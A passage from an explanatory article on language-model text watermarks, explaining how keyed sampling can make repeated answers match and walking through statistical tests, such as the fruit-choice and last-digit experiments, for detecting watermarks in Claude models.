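| SOLO | 50% | 37.1% |

SOLO's guarantee covers only the responses within one request. Ten people who send the same prompt separately would still share a key, and so would the eight separate runs of each prompt in the census.

Mistral's Keyrings reduces the coupling between separate requests. With 64 sets of keys, κ is 1/64, and the formula gives a match rate of 50.8% for two equally likely answers. Mistral tested up to 64 sets and reports that its detector finds 91% to 95% of marked 256-token texts with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. These figures can't be compared with the rates in the table because they come from different texts and a different detector.

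### Different companies, different keys

None of this makes models from different companies agree more often, as long as the companies choose their keys independently, because both Gumbel-max and tournament sampling leave each word's probability unchanged on average over keys. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), this property depends only on the sampling rule, not on how the software produces the seed at each step.

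Suppose one company uses key k and another uses key l. Under those keys, the first company's model gives word x with probability P(x | k), and the second company's model gives it with probability Q(x | l). Any randomness left in the draws, such as the choice of candidates in a tournament, is separate for each company. For that pair of keys, the match rate is therefore

Σ P(x | k) Q(x | l)

The next step is to average over all possible keys. Because the companies choose their keys independently, the average of each product is the product of the two averages. The average of P(x | k) is the model's original probability p(x), and the average of Q(x | l) is q(x). The average match rate is therefore

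Σ p(x)q(x)

This is the match rate for two models without watermarks. The argument extends to words of several tokens when the software masks repeated contexts, because each complete response then also keeps its original probability on average. *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) uses the same independence to analyse messages hidden in text. Numbers computed with the wrong, independent key are unrelated to the tokens that the right key produced.

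The result is an average over possible keys, but any real pair of companies has one particular pair of keys. Suppose two models both split their probability evenly between "lantern" and "ember", and each key strongly favours one of the words. The models will agree on that prompt nearly always if the keys favour the same word, and hardly ever if they don't. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 50%.

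Luck of this kind becomes much less plausible as the number of companies grows. The chance that ten independent keys all favour the same one of two equally likely words is 1 in 512. In the census, models from more than twenty developers share favourites, and luck could produce that result only if such matches recurred in category after category.

### When two models could share their random numbers

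A watermark can couple two models only if they use the same method, key and context, and their tokens match. vLLM's code, for example, computes its pseudorandom numbers from the key, the context and the token IDs. Companies generally build their own token lists, so the same word can have a different ID in each, or be one token in one list and several in another. Even a shared key would then give unrelated random numbers.

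Google and Anthropic both use tournament sampling, but that doesn't mean they use the same key. Anthropic writes that another company's AI "would have a different key" even if it used watermarking.

Open models could be an exception. When a hosting company switches on vLLM's watermark, it applies to every request to that deployment unless the request opts out. If the company used one key for two models that different developers had built from the same base, the models might share a token list, and their answers would then be coupled. There is no evidence that this happened in the census.

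A watermark is more likely to make answers match when the models come from the same company. Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular but has not said whether all Claude models use the same one. If two of them did, and also shared a token list and context, their answers would be coupled in the same way as two responses from one model. The next section examines evidence that Claude models share a pattern.

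The strength of that coupling would depend on how similar the models' probabilities are. Suppose one sibling gives "lantern" 60% and "ember" 40%, and the other gives them 40% and 60%. Independent draws match 48% of the time. One tournament round with shared bits raises this to about 54%, and further rounds move it towards 80%, which is the highest possible rate because it is the overlap of the two distributions. With Gumbel-max sampling, the match rate for this pair is at least 67%, according to a bound that Guo and colleagues take from Daliri and colleagues.

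### Agreement without watermarks

Models agreed with each other before most of these watermarks existed. In 2025, *Artificial Hivemind* found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 used the same phrases to describe iPhone cases. Parikh collected the first census answers, from 44 models, in July 2026, and "serendipity" was the most common answer both then and in autumn.

Claude's text watermark first took effect on 1 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Claudeの“見えない透かし”適用開始 Fable 5.1とMythos 5.1が出力する文やコード、画像に付与 日本も対象* (林, 2026). The Claude answers from July therefore carried no text watermark. In October, OpenAI gave API customers the option to switch on its watermark.

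Claude Opus 4.5 is a more specific test because it gave the most conventional answers of all 105 models. Parikh finished collecting answers in early October. KIberblick's *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026) reports that an email to API customers set 3 November as the start date for watermarking four older models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5. Opus 4.5 was not among them.

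Anthropic seems to have added a text watermark to Opus 4.5 between 13 November and 3 December, at least a month after the census ended. Its lists of 10 and 13 November show a single tick for this model, apparently for signed labels on files rather than for text. By 3 December, the list included text watermarks for Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 were also among the four most conventional models in the census, and they too had no watermark at the time. Claude Fable 5.1, which carried the watermark from its launch, gave somewhat less conventional answers than any of these three, with a surprisal of 1.30 bits against 1.00 to 1.14. This comparison shows that models can be highly conventional without a watermark. It doesn't show that the watermark made Fable's answers less conventional, because the models differ in other ways.

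Results from the open models also suggest that answers can match without a watermark. Parikh ran the OLMo models locally, where a watermark appears only if the user switches it on, and does not mention using one. The largest of them still gave the census favourite more than half the time.

Parikh checked base models by reading their probabilities directly, without drawing any tokens, so random numbers could not have affected the result. Gumbel-max and tournament sampling cannot explain why the base models already leaned towards the census favourites, because both methods act only after the model has computed its probabilities.

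A watermark may still have affected how often some models in the census repeated themselves. Fable 5.1 carried one when Parikh tested it, and the Grok models may have too, if xAI was already marking text by then. If the first token had the same key and context in all eight runs of a prompt, these models would have given fewer different answers than with independent draws. The effect would be largest in categories where a model had no strong favourite.

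## How can one find out which cause is at work?

When a model gives the same word eight times out of eight, the model may assign that word a very high probability, the software may have reused its random numbers, or a program may have stored the first reply and returned it each time. The eight answers look the same in each case, so a tester has to change one part of the set-up at a time and check whether the repetition continues.

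### Ordinary causes to rule out

Some common features of chat services make answers match without any help from training or watermarks:

- A program between the user and the model may store replies and return the stored text whenever the same request arrives.
- The service may run at temperature 0 or with a fixed seed, so that the same prompt always gives the same answer.
- A chatbot may remember earlier conversations, including the last time the user asked it for a word.
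- The company may add a system prompt that the user never sees. Instructions about tone or length can favour some answers over others.
- Two products with different names may run the same model.

Sending each request through the API as a new conversation with no system prompt removes memory and most hidden instructions. Putting a random number at the start of each request prevents the service from returning stored replies, because no two requests are the same. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, put such a number at the start of the system prompt, far enough from the answer to stay outside the watermark's context.

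It is harder to tell whether two products run the same model. If they do, their rates should match for every answer, including the rare ones. Common answers are little use because unrelated models share them, and the census had too few answers to link any single pair of models by their rare answers. A tester would do better to repeat a few prompts many times. Parikh cites work by Tomas Bruckner that recovered known model families from the distributions of their single-token answers.

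If the same text adds a different number of tokens in two products, they probably use different token lists. Equal counts are weaker evidence that the lists match, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the same count for nearly every string that Desyatirikov tried.

### The main tests

Once these causes are out of the way, a tester can proceed in this order:

1. Send one prompt to one model at least 100 times and work out how often two of its answers match.
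2. Send the same prompt to models from other companies and compare their favourites.
3. If the model's token probabilities are available, check whether they predict the repetition.
4. Change the tokens just before the answer without changing what the request means.
5. Change the temperature, after checking that the service applies it.
6. Run the same model with and without the watermark.
7. If the model has a strong favourite, compare its base model with the later training stages to see where the favourite came from.

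The table shows what to expect from a strong favourite and from keyed draws. It also covers stored replies, in case the first checks missed them.

| Test | Strong favourite, independent draws | Spread-out distribution, keyed draws | Stored replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request | Mostly the same word | Mostly or always the same word | Exactly the same text |
| Add a random number at the start of the request | Mostly the same word | Mostly the same word, if the keyed context stays the same | A new reply each time |
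| Change the tokens just before the answer | The same favourite | A different favourite in some contexts | A new reply for each version, which then repeats |
| Read the probabilities before the watermark acts | One word near 1 | Several likely words | Either |
| Raise the temperature | More variety, unless one word has nearly all the probability | Much of the repetition remains | The repetition remains |
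| Switch the watermark off | No change | Repetition falls to the rate that the probabilities predict | No change |
| Ask other companies' models | Agreement if they share the favourite | On average, no more agreement than with independent draws | No extra agreement |

The most direct way to find out is to check the model's token probabilities. If a model gives "lantern" and "ember" a probability of 0.5 each, a hundred answers of "lantern" in a row would show that the draws were not independent. If it gives "lantern" a probability of 0.98, one would expect about 98 of the hundred answers to be "lantern".

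The reading has to be taken before the watermark is applied, though, because tournament sampling changes the probabilities and can make a coupled model look collapsed. When Desyatirikov asked a local copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B to choose among four fruits, the average entropy of the choice was 0.91 bits without a watermark and 0.40 bits after a nine-round tournament.

### Changing the right tokens

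Rewording the question may not change the keyed context. vLLM's watermark doesn't use the prompt. The published version of tournament sampling starts from the prompt's last four tokens, but chat software usually puts a fixed marker between the user's message and the reply. If the marker is at least four tokens long, those four tokens are the same whatever the user writes.

A better method is to have the model write something neutral, such as a number, just before its answer, and to vary what it writes there. This changes the keyed context without changing the meaning of the request. The varied tokens must be close to the answer, because a fixed phrase between them and the answer could fill the context again, as Guo and colleagues found with the phrases that introduce answers in longer replies.

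### Changing the temperature or the model

Raising the temperature makes independent draws more varied. For a model that splits its answers 90/10 between two words, a temperature of 2 lowers the chance that two draws match from 82% to 62.5%. With Gumbel-max sampling and a single key, two answers in the same context always match, whatever the temperature. Changing the temperature may change the word, but the new word will repeat at that setting.

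This test often fails for practical reasons. Almost half the routes in the census ignored a temperature of 0, and recent Claude models such as Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 don't let users set the temperature. Six older Claude models have a watermark that may be unreliable away from the default temperature, so more varied answers from them could come from the flatter distribution, the loss of the watermark or both.

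Switching the watermark on and off isolates its effect better because the model, prompt and temperature stay the same. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, as Guo and colleagues did with vLLM.

Comparing versions of a model from different training stages can show where a strong favourite came from. If the word already leads in the base model, the preference comes from pretraining. If it takes the lead at a later stage, that stage's examples or graders are probably responsible. The comparison needs ordinary random numbers throughout, because a watermark would affect every stage in the same way.

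### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model to write a given four-digit number and then randomly choose either "lantern" or "ember". The tester uses 20 different numbers and sends each request 100 times, which gives 2,000 answers. The table shows invented results for four situations. In the two with keyed draws, the software uses Gumbel-max sampling with a single key.

| Situation | Total for "lantern" | "Lantern" per 100 answers, by number | Match rate, same number | Match rate, different numbers |
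|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favourite, independent draws | 1,000 | 41 to 59 for every number | 50% | 50% |
| Collapse | 1,800 | 84 to 96 for every number | 82% | 82% |
| Coupling | 1,000 | 100 for ten numbers, 0 for ten | 100% | 47% |
| Collapse and coupling | 1,800 | 100 for eighteen numbers, 0 for two | 100% | 81% |

The totals show whether the model has a favourite but not whether its draws are coupled. A collapsed model answers "lantern" 1,800 times with or without a watermark, so the tester has to count the answers for each number separately. If the draws are independent, every number produces "lantern" about 90 times, whereas if they are keyed, most numbers produce it every time and the other two never do.

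If a tester used only one number, coupling alone would produce 100 identical answers. The tester could easily mistake this for complete collapse, even though the model assigns no word an especially high probability.

The variation between the counts measures the coupling. If "lantern" has a probability of 0.9 and the draws are independent, the count in 100 answers has a variance of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9. In the last row the variance is 900, which is 100 times as large, the highest ratio possible with 100 answers. Coupling alone gives the same ratio, with a variance of 2,500 instead of 25.

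Detecting weaker coupling takes many repeats. For a one-round tournament between two equally likely words, the variance of a word's count over 100 repeats is about 13 times what independent draws would give. With eight repeats, as in the census, it is less than twice as large, which would be easy to mistake for chance.

The tester can use the same counts to compare two models. Suppose a second model also shows coupling and says "lantern" for exactly the same ten numbers as the first. The models' answers agree every time when compared for the same number, but only 47% of the time when compared for different numbers. If both models instead drew independently and gave "lantern" 90% of the time, their answers would agree 82% of the time in both comparisons.

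A pattern that depends on the number still doesn't prove there is a watermark. The model might associate 1912 with a shipwreck and choose "lantern" for that reason. Changing the text before the number helps check this, since a watermark depends only on the last few tokens, whereas the model's own associations can depend on the whole sentence.

### Looking for a hidden watermark

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* develops this idea into a statistical test that needs only ordinary replies. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence with one of four fruits. The sentence has one of ten openings, which differ in their verb, followed by one of nine digits repeated several times. The researchers collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations.

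For each combination of opening and digit, the test measures how far the share of answers naming the fruit the model picks most often differs from the usual share after that opening. If the model is watermarked, a given digit should shift the choice in the same direction after every opening. The test's score approaches 10 if one digit shifts the choice after all ten openings while another never does. The researchers then shuffled the 90 results 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a high score.

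Two further tests in the same work look for other kinds of watermark. One applies to schemes that draw their random numbers from a long secret list and start each reply at a random place in it. The tester has the model continue "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the different continuations. Without a watermark, nearly all should differ. If the list has 256 starting places, only about 251 different continuations are likely.

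The other test applies when the software keeps a record of used contexts from one reply to the next. The first reply to a request then carries the mark, but later replies to the same request don't until the software clears the record. The tester compares how often the model picks each of two fruits with and without the mark.

All three tests worked on local models with watermarks. None found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but no company had said these models had one. The results therefore don't show whether the tests would work on a watermarked commercial model.

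### Ten tests of Claude that found nothing

Desyatirikov had a better opportunity in September 2026, because Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has carried a watermark since its launch. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 were not yet on Anthropic's list of models with text watermarks, so they could serve as controls.

Desyatirikov tried the fruit test on Fable 5.1 in ten configurations, with different fruits, number lengths and texts before the answer, and never detected the watermark. One configuration was useless because the model chose "pears" 612 times out of 628. Lack of variety probably doesn't explain the other nine failures, since the same test had worked on a local Qwen model whose choices were even less varied. Too few answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the ten configurations had 5 to 13 answers per combination, and three per combination were enough to detect a nine-round tournament on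 the local model.

The fruit test could still have missed a weaker watermark. On the local model, it rarely detected a one-round tournament even with 1,000 answers per combination, but ten were always enough to detect a two-round tournament. Collecting more answers from Claude might therefore not have helped.

Repeated-context masking, which leaves a token unmarked if its context has already occurred, could also have hidden the watermark. The usual software for open models counts only contexts in the reply, but a company could also count those in the prompt. The test asks the model to copy a number from the prompt, so the context just before the fruit would then count as repeated. When Desyatirikov changed the local model's software to count prompt contexts, the test score fell from 9 to 1, the same as without a watermark, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. Nobody outside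 Anthropic knows whether Claude's software works this way.

### Three ways to be misled

One can get around the problem by having the model build the number itself, for example by asking for "twelve copies of the digit 3". This worked on watermarked local models but also gave a false alarm on one without a watermark, because mentioning the digit made the model associate it with certain fruits. The choice of fruit varied twelve times as much with the digit as when the prompt spelled out the whole number.

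Desyatirikov then asked for two lines in one reply, each with a number and a fruit. Sometimes the second line repeated the number from the first, so that masking would switch off the watermark, and sometimes it used a new number. A difference in the second fruit between the two cases would point to a watermark. The method gave the right result on local models with and without watermarks, but on Claude it indicated a watermark in both Fable 5.1 and the unmarked Haiku 4.5.

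The models were apparently planning their replies. Fable chose "bananas" on the first line 42% of the time when asked for the same number twice, but only 13% when asked for two different numbers. No context had repeated yet, so masking could not have caused this difference. Neither model ever repeated its first fruit on the second line, so the difference in first choices affected the second line too. Only the control from the same company revealed the problem.

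The test could also miss a watermark in Claude because of how Claude tokenizes numbers. Qwen treats each digit as a separate token, but Anthropic's token counts suggest that Claude groups digits in threes. Twelve digits therefore fill twelve tokens in Qwen but only four in Claude, plus a space on each side. If the watermark's context is longer than that, it includes part of the opening. A given number then no longer pushes the choice in the same direction after every opening, and the test finds nothing.

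### A shift that depends on the last digit

The final design used a 40-digit number, which takes up about 16 tokens in Claude with its spaces. The prompt showed the number with a space after every digit, and the model had to write it without spaces, so the unspaced form first appeared in the reply. Nine versions differed only in the last digit. After writing the number, the model had to choose between plums, limes, dates and kiwis.

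Fable 5.1 chose "kiwis" 68% of the time when the last digit was 1 and 72% when it was 2, but only 19% to 24% of the time when it was 3, 5 or 6. For each model, Desyatirikov calculated the average share of its favourite fruit for each digit, allowing for the effect of the openings, and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. The difference was 0.57 for Fable, 0.07 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Sonnet 5.

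Desyatirikov had set the criteria for a positive result in advance, and the experiment failed one of them. Fable's safety filter refused 44% of the requests, and it refused requests with some final digits much more often than others. The filter could have created the pattern by blocking requests that would have led to certain fruits. This seems unlikely, since the refusal rate had almost no correlation with the choice of fruit and the gap was still 0.55 among combinations with few refusals. But these checks were not part of the plan, so Desyatirikov called the result "inconclusive".

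A model without a watermark can also produce a gap of this size. Qwen3-8B without a watermark had a gap of 0.59 in the same test because its choice of fruit depended on the last digit. Fable's gap is therefore not enough by itself to show that a watermark was responsible.

### The same models after marking

By 8 November, Anthropic's list included text watermarks for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. Desyatirikov repeated the test on both models with the same prompts and added two newer models. The last column shows how closely each model's pattern across the nine digits matches Fable's, with 1 being a perfect match.

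| Model | Month | On Anthropic's list of marked models | Gap between digits | Correlation with Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 | 0.89 |

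The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence that the shift comes from a watermark. The model's name and the prompts stayed the same, and the filter refused none of the requests, yet Sonnet 5 developed a gap almost as large as Fable's, with a very similar pattern. Different keys would give unrelated patterns, so the similarity suggests that these Claude models share a key. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation.

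The evidence is still incomplete. Sonnet 5's result narrowly missed the threshold for a positive finding under the rules fixed for November, and Anthropic could have changed something else about the model between the two tests. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear shift after being added to the list. Its sensitivity to temperature settings can't explain this, because Desyatirikov used the defaults.

If the pattern does come from a shared key, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 make coupled draws when they answer this prompt, but the effect on their agreement is small. Their averages for the nine digits imply that the shared pattern makes both models answer "kiwis" about 3 percentage points more often than unrelated patterns would. Matches on the other three fruits would add to that. The effect would be smaller for a word that both models nearly always give.

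### What outsiders can still check

Anthropic's detector could show whether these replies carry a watermark, but it is in private preview, and Desyatirikov had not received access. It would be little help with single words, since Anthropic says detection works poorly on small samples. Finding a watermark in a longer text would not prove that it had determined a particular word.

The comparison with unmarked Claude models is also no longer possible, because all 19 models on Anthropic's list had text watermarks by 3 December. Older answers can partly replace it. Parikh has published every reply in the census with its date, including those Claude Opus 4.5 gave before it had a watermark. Someone could send the model the same prompts again and see whether it now repeats itself more often, although any other change Anthropic has made since would also affect the result.
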